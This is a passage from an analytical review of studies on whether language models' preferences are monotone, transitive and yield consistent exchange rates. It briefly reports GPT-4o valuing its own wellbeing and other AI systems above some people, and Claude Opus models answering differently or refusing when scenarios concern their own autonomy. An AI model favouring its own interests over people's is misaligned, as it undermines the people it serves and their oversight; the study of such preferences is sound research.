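Ajayi and colleagues studied many more series, with 3,000 curves for each of 16 model configurations. Their ladders vary quality rather than quantity (a better generator, for instance, rather than more generators), so the results do not directly measure how models respond to a rising number of bicycles or dollars.

When two versions from the same ladder appeared side by side, the models chose the better one in 97.3% of answers. When each version appeared against the same outside statement, only 59.5% of the seven-point curves never fell, with individual configurations ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. The researchers conclude that models can identify the better version but do not apply that ranking in other comparisons.

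The gap between 97.3% and 59.5% is misleadingly large because the first figure counts single answers and the second counts whole curves. A curve has six steps between neighbouring versions and fails if it falls at any of them. If each step were independently in the right order 92% of the time, about 60% of curves would pass. Counting the direct comparisons by whole ladders also gives a lower figure, since the models answered all 42 questions correctly for only 817 of 1,500 combinations of model and ladder, or 54%.

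The lowest score, 10.1%, is for the base version of GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. This version has not been trained as an assistant. The researchers read its probabilities directly, while the other models answered each question 20 times. Shares out of 20 often tie, but exact probabilities almost never do, so even a tiny fall makes a curve fail. The appendix attributes the low score to curves that run in the wrong direction, but 87.4% of this model's curves show a significant upward trend, so the finer scale is a more likely explanation. Excluding this base model raises the average to 62.8%.

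Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the best strict score, but only 58.0% of its curves show a significant upward trend, the lowest share in the study, and its average curve is nearly flat. Constant curves pass the strict test, so some of Opus's lead may come from statements that it always or never chooses, whichever version it sees.

Chance is probably not the main cause of the falls. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero, so repeating a question in the same order adds little variation. They report that most choice shares were near 0% or 100%. Position bias could still be a cause. If a model chooses the fourth version in both orders but the fifth only when it comes first, the share falls from 100% to 50% and the curve fails the check. The answers are inconsistent, but the majority has become a tie rather than switching back. The "erratic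 flip" rate would separate such ties from actual switches back, but the paper gives no values for it.

Poorly ordered ladders could also produce falls, and the audit reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Human reviewers first had 35 ladders revised. The judge model then tested 146 ladders, of which 123 passed the direct comparisons, 124 passed the check for unintended changes and 109 passed the ranking test. The judge came from OpenAI, as did six of the tested configurations, but models from other developers agreed with its rankings almost as often. A stronger objection is that comparing versions side by side makes small differences obvious. A model in the main experiment sees one version at a time and may miss them.

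Results also differ by subject. Among configurations without reasoning, 68% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. With reasoning, the figures were 89%, 43% and 39%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, which are sharper for religion than for the survival of species. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The religion score comes from only one ladder, so a single badly worded step could lower it for every model. The personal freedom score comes from three ladders, and the life and species score from four.

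### What reasoning and size change

The study tested six models both with and without reasoning (working through the question before answering). The table gives the percentage of curves that never fell.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
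| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

With reasoning, all three GPT-5.4 models improved considerably, Opus and Nvidia's Nemotron improved a little, and GLM-4.5 got worse. These results don't show that reasoning makes models consistent in general. The reasoning runs also used a prompt that told the model to take its time, so both the instructions and the model's settings changed.

Part of the improvement could come from an increase in constant curves. In each GPT-5.4 model, reasoning reduced the proportion of curves with a significant upward trend by 9 to 12 percentage points, even as more curves passed the strict test. A model that used reasoning to reach the same verdict on an outside statement at every step would produce both changes. It would still be more consistent, but fewer series would have a switch point to measure.

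Reasoning helped least where the models were least consistent. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 rose from 56% to 90% on life and species but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning brings out a ranking the model already has rather than creating one.

The results do not support the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that larger models have more coherent preferences. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Nano with reasoning scored higher than GPT-5.4 without it. Meta's Llama 3.1, with only 8 billion parameters, reached 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. However, three models from one family are too few to establish how size affects coherence. Developers also often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, a process known as distillation, so a small model's consistency may come from a larger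 one. The researchers suggest that distillation may itself make preferences more coherent, but they did not test this.

### Payments for waiting, walking and pain

The choices in *Cash or Comfort?* are closer to the kind of series an exchange rate needs, because they trade sums of money against minutes, kilometres and levels of pain. Six models, all from 2024 or early 2025, acted as assistants and decided whether a user should accept a payment for waiting, walking, going hungry or receiving an electric shock. Most models refused small payments and accepted larger ones. Apart from a few cases, the switch was sharp and did not reverse as the payment rose.

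In several of the exceptions, some models tended to refuse exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting smaller and larger sums. This was clearest for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 when the user had to wait for an appointment, and for Llama 3.3 when the user had to wait for food. DeepSeek's fitted price for an hour's wait is €1.82, so when it refuses €10 for the same wait, it switches back to a choice it had already abandoned. No plausible valuation of time explains why €10 would be worse than €9. A series of amounts that skips round numbers would miss these refusals, and one that uses only €1, €10, €100 and €1,000 could consist largely of them.

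Choices can also reverse when the payment stays fixed and the inconvenience shrinks. Models should be more likely to accept as the wait gets shorter, but most of them rejected or undervalued payments for no wait, in some cases as much as €1,000, and every model did so in at least one scenario. When asked to explain, models often called an offer of money for nothing suspicious. People show a similar distrust of free offers. Refusing is understandable if the model doubts the offer, but then zero minutes differs from the other waits in more than length. As with GPT-4o's behaviour at intensity zero, measurements can be least reliable at the end of the scale where nothing bad happens.

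In the pain scenario, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave noisy answers throughout, and Mixtral, an open model by the French company Mistral, refused every payment. Mixtral accepted even the smallest payment for an hour's wait for food. Both of its series are consistent, but they give only bounds on its prices, below €0.10 for hunger and above €1,000 for pain. The paper nevertheless averages Mixtral's four prices to get €252.72, almost all of which comes from entering the pain bound as €1,000.

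The researchers estimated each price with a logistic curve, then resampled the answers 2,000 times and refit the curve each time to measure the uncertainty. Every refit assumes that the model switches only once, so the measured uncertainty doesn't include doubt about that assumption. DeepSeek's price of €1.82 has a standard deviation of about €0.10, so it looks very reliable despite the refusals at round amounts.

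Even when a model's choices followed a regular curve within each version of a question, its price could change between versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price for an hour's wait fell from €11.09 to €6.74 when the user asked for help in the first person. Llama accepted about €0.96 in English but refused every payment up to €1,000 in Chinese.

### Sure amounts against gambles

The lowest failure rates come from the benchmark by Mikaelson and colleagues, in which models choose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Each model answers 21 series of these choices. Eight involve tokens and vary who receives them and what they can be used for. The other 13 describe realistic decisions, such as choosing between a crop that yields either seven tonnes or one tonne of grain per hectare and a crop with a guaranteed yield. As the guaranteed amount rises, the model should switch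 once from the gamble to the sure option.

The researchers use a series's switch point only if the series passes a check they call a gate. A series fails if the share of sure choices drops from one amount to the next by more than both 5 percentage points and 2.25 standard errors of the difference. It also fails if the fitted switch point lies at the end of the range, or if the model makes an obviously bad choice, such as taking the lowest sure amount or preferring the gamble to the highest one.

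This rule is far more forgiving than the strict test because it counts only reversals that are unlikely to be noise. With 50 trials at each amount, a fall from 100% to 88% counts as a reversal, but a fall from 60% to 40% does not, because chance alone could produce it. A series could therefore pass even if its majority choice switched, switched back and switched again near the crossing.

Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, such as GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 5. Among the older models, 16 of 147 series (11%) failed the gate, compared with 6 of 147 (4%) among the newer ones. These counts include failures for any reason, so fewer series may have had real reversals.

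The comparison leaves out Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has no predecessor in the benchmark. Only 6 of its 21 series were usable. Adding it to the newer group would raise the failures from 6 of 147 series to 21 of 168 (12.5%), slightly above the older group's rate. The improvement therefore applies to seven families of mostly large models, and a current model can still fail most of its series.

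One scenario produced irregular choices even from models that were otherwise regular. It offers a pension fund either a certain annual return or an even chance of 12% or 2% over ten years. The average of the two returns is 7%, but in some replies the models compounded them over the decade, which gives an expected growth factor of about 2.16, or roughly 8% a year. A model that averages in one reply and compounds in the next has two thresholds, and mixing them can make the curve uneven. The researchers found 74 replies to this scenario that used such specialised calculations, most of them from newer models.

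### Sharp switches and the exception of Claude Opus 5

Most of the current models switch abruptly. In the basic token game, the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 choose it over a sure 9 tokens but not over a sure 10. Their estimated switch point is 9.50, with an interval from 9.02 to 9.98, which is the gap between those two amounts.

Mikaelson and colleagues call a switch gradual if the probability of the sure choice takes at least one full step of the scale to rise from 25% to 75%. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, which is made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, switched gradually in several scenarios, while the other models rarely or never did. Human choices usually change gradually. A sharp switch makes a monotonicity test easier to pass, since choice probabilities near 0 or 1 leave little room for chance reversals. Newer models may have a low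 failure rate partly because their choices are less random.

Claude Opus 5's switch point varied more over repeated runs than those of the three other leading models in that test, with a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens against at most 0.034. The paper's own figures therefore contradict its text, which describes Opus as the more stable model. Changing the order of the options moved Opus's switch point by as much as 0.95 tokens and left the others' unchanged. Opus was also more cautious in 9 of the 13 realistic scenarios than in plain gambles of the same size, and the difference was largest when the scenario concerned its own autonomy.

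Opus's series in the token game were still regular. The researchers withheld several of Qwen's comparisons in that game because of reversals, but none of Opus's. Opus's switch point moves with the context, which a monotonicity test cannot detect because it uses only one series at a time.

Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, refused so many of the forced-choice questions that the researchers left it out of the analysis. When the scenario concerned the AI's autonomy, the model refused 89% of the questions that described the gamble first and only 1% of those that described the sure option first. If refusals depend this much on the wording, a curve drawn from the remaining answers may not represent the model's behaviour over the whole series.

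### Why newer models reverse less often

Mikaelson and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to newer models calculating the gamble's expected value (its average payoff) and choosing whichever option is worth more. A model that does this every time switches exactly once, because it compares a rising amount with a fixed one.

Several results support this explanation. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the switch point in the token game rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A model that strictly followed expected value would switch at about 9.5. Earlier models also came closer to expected value when the prompt asked them to write out their reasoning before answering.

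The researchers then examined the models' written explanations, including all 13,538 replies that went against expected value. In most models, at least 93% of these replies stated an expected value, and miscalculation explained no more than 5% of the deviations, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%. Older models' deviations came more often from letting details of the scenario override the calculation than from errors in arithmetic. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that ignored the scenario altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Such explanations do not always reflect how a model reached its answer, but here they agree with the change in the models' choices.

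In the cases where models answered consistently, the prompt suggested one clear rule, which was not always to maximise expected value. In some scenarios a low outcome triggers a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge, and some models seemed to treat avoiding it as an absolute rule. Their switch points were well away from the expected value but hardly moved when the researchers reworded the prompt. Answers were much less stable when the scenario left open whether to maximise a quantity or to be cautious.

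When a model chooses between a car and a growing number of bicycles, the prompt contains no figure that it can calculate and compare with the offer, so it has to supply the relative value itself. Failures may therefore be more common for exchange rates between different goods than the low rate for gambles suggests. The refusals of €10 in *Cash or Comfort?* show that a series can go wrong when nothing in the prompt sets the price, even if the stakes are countable, but they come from older models.

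## Testing for cycles among three outcomes

A reversal in a stake series implies a preference cycle only if the model also prefers the larger stake, which most experimenters assume without testing. Having the model choose between each pair of three outcomes tests for cycles without that assumption. The outcomes need not be quantities, so a triad can combine a car, a kettle and a change in tax law.

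### The chance level

Each pair in a triad has two possible answers, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. Six of them match the six ways of ranking A, B and C. The other two are cycles, either A over B, B over C and C over A, or the same three choices reversed. A chooser that tossed a coin for every pair would therefore produce cycles in 25% of triads. A cycle rate of 20% is barely better than chance, even though it means that 80% of triads have no cycle.

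Triads are enough to detect longer cycles too. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. It must also choose between A and C. If it picks C, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if it picks A, then A, C and D do. This works only if the researcher tests every pair, and the number of pairs grows quickly. A set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million triads, so large studies take samples.

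A single odd answer can create many cycles or none. If a model's choices follow a consistent ranking of 500 outcomes, except that it chooses the worst over the best, each of the other 498 outcomes forms a cycle with that pair. If the model instead reverses two neighbours in the ranking, no cycle appears, because its answers fit a ranking with those two swapped.

### Transitivity for choice probabilities

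Models answer with some randomness, so researchers state transitivity in terms of choice probabilities. Write P(A,B) for the probability that the model chooses A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

if P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½, then P(A,C) ≥ ½.

This condition rules out majority cycles. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) explains that it holds exactly when some utility function assigns A a number at least as high as B's whenever P(A,B) is at least one half.

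Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) to be at least as large as the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C). A is further above C than it is above B, so the choice between A and C should be at least as clear. Thurstone's model satisfies the strong condition if every outcome has the same amount of noise, but guarantees only the weak condition if the noise differs between outcomes.

The mixture model of transitive preferences starts from a different idea. The chooser has no fixed ranking and draws one at random for each question, but every ranking it can draw is transitive. P(A,B) is then the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. No transitive ranking can put A over B, B over C and C over A. At most two of these can be true on any draw, so their three probabilities add up to at most 2. Since P(C,A) = 1 − P(A,C), this gives the triangle inequality:

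P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

For sets of up to five outcomes, the mixture model holds if and only if every triad satisfies this inequality for every ordering of its outcomes. The conditions can give different results, as these four triads show.

| P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Weak | Strong | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Holds | Holds | Holds (0.85) |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Holds | Fails | Holds (0.65) |
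| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Holds | Fails | Fails (1.20) |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fails | Fails | Holds (1.00) |

### A majority cycle made of transitive rankings

The bottom row comes from a chooser that draws one of three rankings with equal probability.

| Ranking drawn | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority choice | A (2/3) | B (2/3) | C (2/3) |

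Every ranking is transitive, but the majority choices form a cycle. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with one chooser using three rankings in place of three voters. A language model might behave this way if it sometimes judged the outcomes by cost, sometimes by safety and sometimes by convenience. Each outcome has the same average position across the rankings, so a random utility model with one stable average per outcome would fit these choices poorly.

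A majority cycle does not prove that the model ever ranks the outcomes in a circle. The distinction matters little for exchange rates, because either way, no single set of values for the outcomes can reproduce the majority choices.

The distinction matters more for the best-known evidence of intransitivity in people. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky used gambles that ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00, through an 8/24 chance of $4.75, to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Neighbouring gambles differ so little in probability that people may choose by the payoff, but the difference in probability between the two ends is obvious. Tversky selected participants who had shown this tendency in a preliminary session, and several of them later violated weak stochastic transitivity. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) reconsidered data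 from more than twenty studies of people and animals and found that many of the supposed violations were consistent with the mixture model, so the participants may have been moving between transitive rankings.

### Tversky's gambles with Llama models

Song and colleagues gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 five sets of five gambles, three from Tversky and two from a later human experiment. Each model chose between every pair of gambles within a set, in both orders and in six prompt formats, which differed in how they expressed the probability and the prize. Repeating this with ten random seeds produced 60,000 answers, or 20 from each model for each pair in each format.

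The researchers then calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well a transitive model and an unrestricted one account for the answers. They treated values above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity and values below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors fell below 0.316, ten for the mixture model and one for weak stochastic transitivity. Seven of the 11 came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Eight came from prompts that gave the probabilities as percentages, although the gambles were the same as in the versions with fractions.

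All 11 violations came from versions that Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions, and none from the base versions. Song and colleagues suggest that this training may have made the answers more variable. But the base versions could have avoided violations without ranking the gambles. A model that always picked the first gamble would score one half on every pair after pooling, and probabilities of one half satisfy every condition in the table above. It would get a Bayes factor of about 1 for weak stochastic transitivity and a much larger one, perhaps close to 20, for the mixture model. The base versions' results consistently favoured the mixture model, which fits both a real but variable ranking and answers that ignore the gambles.

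### What a falling cycle rate shows

A model with a perfectly stable ranking will still produce some cycles if the researcher takes one noisy answer for each pair. The probability of a cycle is

P(A,B) × P(B,C) × [1 − P(A,C)] + [1 − P(A,B)] × [1 − P(B,C)] × P(A,C).

Suppose the model ranks A above B above C, with choice probabilities of 0.90 for A over B, 0.90 for B over C and 0.95 for A over C. The formula gives 0.0405 + 0.0095 = 0.05, so 5% of sampled triads are cycles. If the model keeps the same ranking but becomes more decisive, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.999, the rate drops to about 0.1%.

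This complicates the best-known result on cycles in language models. Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open and 5 commercial models on 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In randomly sampled triads, cycles became much rarer as models improved on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the rate was below 1% for the largest models. They interpret this as increasing coherence. However, their figure plots the probability of cycles in sampled preferences, which seems to include cycles caused by noise. They also found that larger models chose more decisively, which could by itself sharply reduce sampled cycles.

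Decisiveness cannot explain the whole result, though. A model that gave a firm but arbitrary answer to every pair would still have cycles in 25% of triads. If a model chose A over B with probability 0.90, B over C with probability 0.90, and C over A with probability 0.95, 77% of samples of that triad would be cycles. A rate below 1% is therefore good evidence that the largest models' choices come close to a single ranking. The higher rates in smaller models are much weaker evidence that they lack one, since a small model with a 5% cycle rate could have the same ranking and noisier answers.

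To compare models fairly, a researcher could count cycles in majority choices, using enough trials to identify each majority reliably, or calculate how many cycles noise alone would produce given how decisive each model is. If a model's probabilities were typically 0.99, 0.99 and 0.999, as in the example above, noise would produce cycles in only about 0.1% of triads. An observed rate of 1% would then mean that roughly 0.9% of triads contain majority cycles.

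Mazeika and colleagues also report that a fitted utility model predicts held-out choices more accurately for larger language models. This supports their interpretation, but noisy choices are harder to predict even when the ranking is stable. Their fitting procedure can end by filling in untested pairs with the utility model's predictions. A cycle count should leave these pairs out, because a utility function can never produce a cycle.

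The choice of outcomes also affects the rate. Cycles are more likely among outcomes of similar value, but a random triad from this list will often contain outcomes as far apart as a kayak and an asteroid impact, which a stable chooser can rank easily. Ajayi and colleagues drew on the same list but compared better and worse versions of an outcome with a fixed alternative. Even with reasoning, 41% of GPT-5.4's curves fell at some step. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which proposes evaluating AI systems against the axioms of decision theory, cites this work and describes the strength of the earlier finding as contested. Both results can be right, since a random triad seldom contains two versions of the same outcome.

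### Cycles among investment portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on sets of three investment portfolios, describing each portfolio by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. Their transitivity score depends on which portfolio in each pair a model favours across both presentation orders, and it has no sampling noise for the seven open models.

In Buchanan and Foster's separate monotonicity test, every model favoured the portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. (The paper's text gives the lowest score as 0.957, but its table lists 0.857 for Haiku.) Buchanan and Foster score only triads in which the A–B and B–C choices already form a chain, so random choices would score 0.50 on average, rather than the 0.75 they would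 score if all triads counted. Haiku's score means that about one in seven of the scored triads was a cycle. Sampling error may explain some of these cycles, because Buchanan and Foster estimated Haiku's probabilities from 25 answers to each question.

The transitivity score also averages over comparisons that differ greatly in difficulty, and many of them are easy. In a third of the pairs, one portfolio was better on both return and risk, and the open models always chose it in both orders. When a higher return came with a higher risk, they picked the same position in both orders, and so switched portfolios, 14% of the time. This rose to 42% when the two portfolios had about equal utility.

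Scores also changed with the wording. Ministral 3, a small model from Mistral, scored 0.994 with the standard prompt but 0.893 when the same portfolios appeared in a compact table. The score for Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.986 to 0.890 when the researchers rephrased the instructions in neutral terms.

Cycles can occur even in a model that closely follows a utility function. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose according to their own formula, which rewards return and penalises risk. In the more risk-averse of their two versions, the formula explained 99% of the variation in the trained model's strength of preference, yet 5 of the 120 triads they scored, about 4%, were cycles. Such cycles can arise when the model picks the option the formula ranks lower in a few close comparisons.

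All twelve models did worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives. This axiom requires the odds between two portfolios to stay the same when the researcher adds a third that is worse than both. A score of 1 means that the odds do not change, and the models' averages ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean that the odds changed by a factor of about 15. If they fell from 150:1 to 10:1, the model would still favour the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not.

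### Reasoning and the axioms of expected utility

Buchanan and Foster required an immediate answer, whereas Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared models with and without reasoning. They tested the four axioms that together guarantee that a chooser's preferences fit expected utility theory:

- **Completeness:** the model should choose the same option in both orders.
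- **Transitivity:** its choices within a triad should be consistent.
- **Continuity:** it should switch only once between a sure $20 and a lottery that pays $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 goes from 0 to 100% in steps of five points.
- **Independence:** its choice between two lotteries should survive when the researcher mixes the same third lottery into both.

Models met the requirements more often with reasoning than without, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements. For continuity and independence, however, models were prompted to maximise their monetary gain, so they could pass by calculating expected values.

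The transitivity questions do not always state a goal, so they are closer to a test of the model's own ranking. One triad consists of telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent when that leads to a death. The model has to decide which is morally better in each pair. Reasoning may help by making the model more likely to apply the same principle in all three comparisons.

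These prompts accept "Indifferent" as an answer, which changes the failure rate expected by chance. Three possible answers to each of three questions give 27 patterns, and 13 of them fit a ranking that allows ties. Of the other 14, 2 are strict cycles and 12 are milder inconsistencies, such as indifference between A and B and between B and C but a preference for A over C. Random answers would fail 52% of triads if every inconsistency counted as a failure, but only 7% if only strict cycles did.

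Tak and colleagues also steered a small Qwen model towards anger, joy, sadness or fear, either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by altering the model's internal activity. Both methods slightly reduced compliance with the axioms, and stronger steering reduced it more. A score from a neutral prompt may therefore overstate compliance for a model that plays an emotional character.

### From a ranking to a rate

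Even a ranking with no cycles only puts bounds on exchange rates. Suppose a model ranks eight outcomes from best to worst: 12 bicycles, 60 kettles, one car, 8 bicycles, 40 kettles, 7 kettles, one bicycle, 3 kettles. None of the 56 triads is a cycle. The ranking shows that the car is worth between 8 and 12 bicycles, that a bicycle is worth between 3 and 7 kettles, and that the car is worth between 40 and 60 kettles. Multiplying the two bicycle rates implies that the car is worth between 8 × 3 = 24 and 12 × 7 = 84 kettles. This range contains the direct one, so the ranking cannot show whether the rates agree.

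The model's actual switch points might be 11 bicycles for the car, 6 kettles for a bicycle and 44 kettles for the car, all of which fit the ranking. Multiplying the first two predicts 66 kettles for the car, but the measured value is 44, so the chain residual is ln 66 − ln 44 ≈ 0.41. If a bicycle is worth six kettles at every quantity, triads would expose this disagreement only if they included a suitable amount, such as 46 kettles. Someone trading with the model could still exploit the disagreement. Andrews cites work by Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showing that money pumps can exploit intransitive rankings from language models.

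A finer set of amounts would narrow the bounds, but measuring the rates directly and comparing them tests their agreement with far fewer questions. More decisive answers would not help. Buchanan and Foster point out that as the randomness in a model's answers shrinks towards zero, its choices show only the order of the utilities, not the distances between them. Mazeika and colleagues need those distances to calculate exchange rates from fitted utilities.

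The portfolio results suggest that errors in exchange rates are most likely to come from choices made near indifference. According to Buchanan and Foster, the intensity of a model's preferences is unstable, but this affects its choices only when it is nearly indifferent between the options. Exchange rates are calculated from switch points, where the model is indifferent. They can therefore change with the order of the options or the wording of the prompt even when the model ranks clearly different outcomes without any cycles.

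## Exchange rates calculated from fitted utility curves

A ranking of outcomes only puts bounds on an exchange rate. To get a single figure, Mazeika and colleagues convert a model's choices into utilities and fit a smooth curve to the utilities of each good. They do not search for the amount at which a particular choice flips. Consistency checks on the fitted curves therefore cannot reveal some failures that checks on the raw choices can.

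### From choices to curves

Each experiment starts with a list of goods, such as lives saved in different countries, and a list of quantities. Every combination is an outcome of the form "N units of X", and the model chooses between pairs of these outcomes.

Ten goods at ten quantities would give 100 outcomes and 4,950 pairs. Asking about every pair would take too many queries, so the default is to ask about 2n log₂ n pairs for n outcomes, or roughly 1,330 here. The procedure first compares each outcome with two others chosen at random and fits a set of utilities. It then adds pairs in batches, favouring those whose outcomes have similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far, and refits after each batch.

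The fit uses Thurstone's random utility model, which estimates a separate average utility for every outcome. At this stage, nothing links different quantities of the same good, so twelve bicycles can have a higher fitted utility than fourteen.

A second fit supplies the link. For each good X, the researchers fit a curve to the average utilities:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X.

Since ln 1 is zero, b_X is the utility of a single unit. The slope a_X sets how fast utility rises with quantity. Each doubling of the quantity adds about 0.69 × a_X to the utility, so the hundredth unit adds much less than the second. If the mean squared error of the curve exceeds 0.05, the researchers drop the good and report no rate for it.

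The appendix covers the last step in one sentence. It describes "combining forward and backward comparisons" to find how many units of one good equal some amount of another, and adds that the resulting rates are reciprocal, so that a single pivot good can serve as the reference for all the others. It gives no formula for the combination. The basic conversion, however, follows from the curves. N_X units of X are worth as much as N_Y units of Y when

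a_Y ln N_Y + b_Y = a_X ln N_X + b_X,

and solving for N_Y gives

N_Y = exp((a_X ln N_X + b_X − b_Y)/a_Y).

The latest version of the paper, from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, moves this method from the main text to an appendix. The procedure and the rates are unchanged from the February 2025 version.

### GPT-4o's rates

The best-known rates are for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which several generations of models have since replaced. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, with Japan as the pivot. It also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It valued about ten Christian lives the same as one atheist life. The researchers note that the model may deny ranking lives this way when asked directly.

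Another experiment used quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health) for particular people and AI systems. GPT-4o's choices put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people.

Some of these rates may depend on extrapolation beyond the data. The plot of GPT-4o's curves covers about 0.1 to 10 life years, so two amounts within that range can differ by a factor of 100 at most, but the chart of exchange rates for individuals has a scale from 0.00001 to 1,000. Any rate more extreme than 100 to 1 relies on at least one curve continuing in the same way beyond the plotted amounts.

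A large rate can also come from a mild preference if the model's utility changes little with quantity. If two goods have the same slope a, a rate of ten to one requires a utility gap of a × ln 10 between equal quantities. This gap is 1.15 with a slope of 0.5 and only 0.23 with a slope of 0.1. If the noise σ is 0.5 for each outcome and both sides have equal numbers of lives, the model would choose the favoured group in 95% of trials at the steeper slope and 63% at the shallower one.

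### Conversions that always chain

Suppose we convert N_X units of X into Y with the formula above, and then convert the resulting N_Y units of Y into Z. The second conversion gives

ln N_Z = (a_Y ln N_Y + b_Y − b_Z)/a_Z.

The first conversion chose N_Y so that a_Y ln N_Y + b_Y equals a_X ln N_X + b_X. Substituting this in gives

ln N_Z = (a_X ln N_X + b_X − b_Z)/a_Z,

which is exactly the direct conversion from X to Z. The numbers for Y have dropped out. All three amounts have the same utility, so the route between them makes no difference. The same is true of any curves that rise steadily, whether or not they are logarithmic.

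A chain check on these conversions at matched quantities will therefore always give a residual of zero, apart from rounding. The fitted utilities cannot contain cycles even if the model's raw choices are full of them, so the zero residual is not evidence about the model.

### Unit rates that do not multiply

Unit rates behave differently. Suppose X is cars, Y is bicycles and Z is kettles, and a fit gives them slopes of 1, 0.5 and 1 and single-unit utilities of 2, 1 and 0, respectively. The formula then gives these equivalents.

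| Starting amount | Converted into | Equivalent amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 car | bicycles | e² ≈ 7.4 |
| 1 bicycle | kettles | e ≈ 2.7 |
| 1 car | kettles | e² ≈ 7.4 |
| 7.4 bicycles | kettles | e² ≈ 7.4 |
| 1 bicycle | cars | 1/e ≈ 0.37 |

Multiplying the first two rates gives a value of 7.4 × 2.7 ≈ 20.1 kettles for a car, but the direct rate is 7.4. The chain residual is 1, which means the two values differ by a factor of 2.7. Yet a model that chose by these utilities would be transitive. Offered fifteen kettles or a car, it would take the kettles, which have a utility of 2.7 against the car's 2. It could not be exploited by a money pump either, since it would refuse to give twenty kettles for 7.4 bicycles.

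Multiplying the value of one bicycle by the number of bicycles wrongly assumes a constant exchange rate. The fitted utility curve for bicycles has a shallower slope than the curve for kettles, so the value of bicycles in kettles grows only with the square root of their number. One bicycle is worth 2.7 kettles, but 7.4 bicycles are worth only 7.4 kettles.

For logarithmic curves the residual has a simple form:

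ln(predicted rate) − ln(direct rate) = (b_X − b_Y)(1/a_Y − 1/a_Z).

The error in the predicted rate is zero only if one unit of X is worth exactly one unit of Y, or if Y and Z have the same slope. Even a modest difference in slope can produce a sizable error. With slopes of 0.5 for Y and 0.4 for Z and a utility gap of 1 between X and Y, the predicted rate is too low by a factor of about 1.6.

Reciprocal rates have the same problem. If one car is worth 7.4 bicycles, a reader would expect one bicycle to be worth 1/7.4 ≈ 0.14 cars, but the curves give 0.37. The first rate compares one car with several bicycles, while the second compares one bicycle with a fraction of a car. The two rates are certain to agree only if the curves have equal slopes.

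Mazeika and colleagues avoid this mismatch by combining the two directions. One way to do that would be to average the logarithm of the forward rate with that of the inverted backward rate. In the example, a car would then be worth about 4.5 bicycles and a bicycle 0.22 cars, which are reciprocal. But the rates still wouldn't chain. A bicycle would also be worth 4.5 kettles, so converting through bicycles would again make a car worth 20.1 kettles, while the direct rate would still be 7.4.

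If every good had the same slope, the exchange rates would hold at all quantities and the unit rates would multiply exactly, again by arithmetic alone. So a chain check on fitted curves either cannot fail or fails because the slopes differ, and neither result shows whether the model's own choices are consistent with each other.

### Reading rates off a pivot

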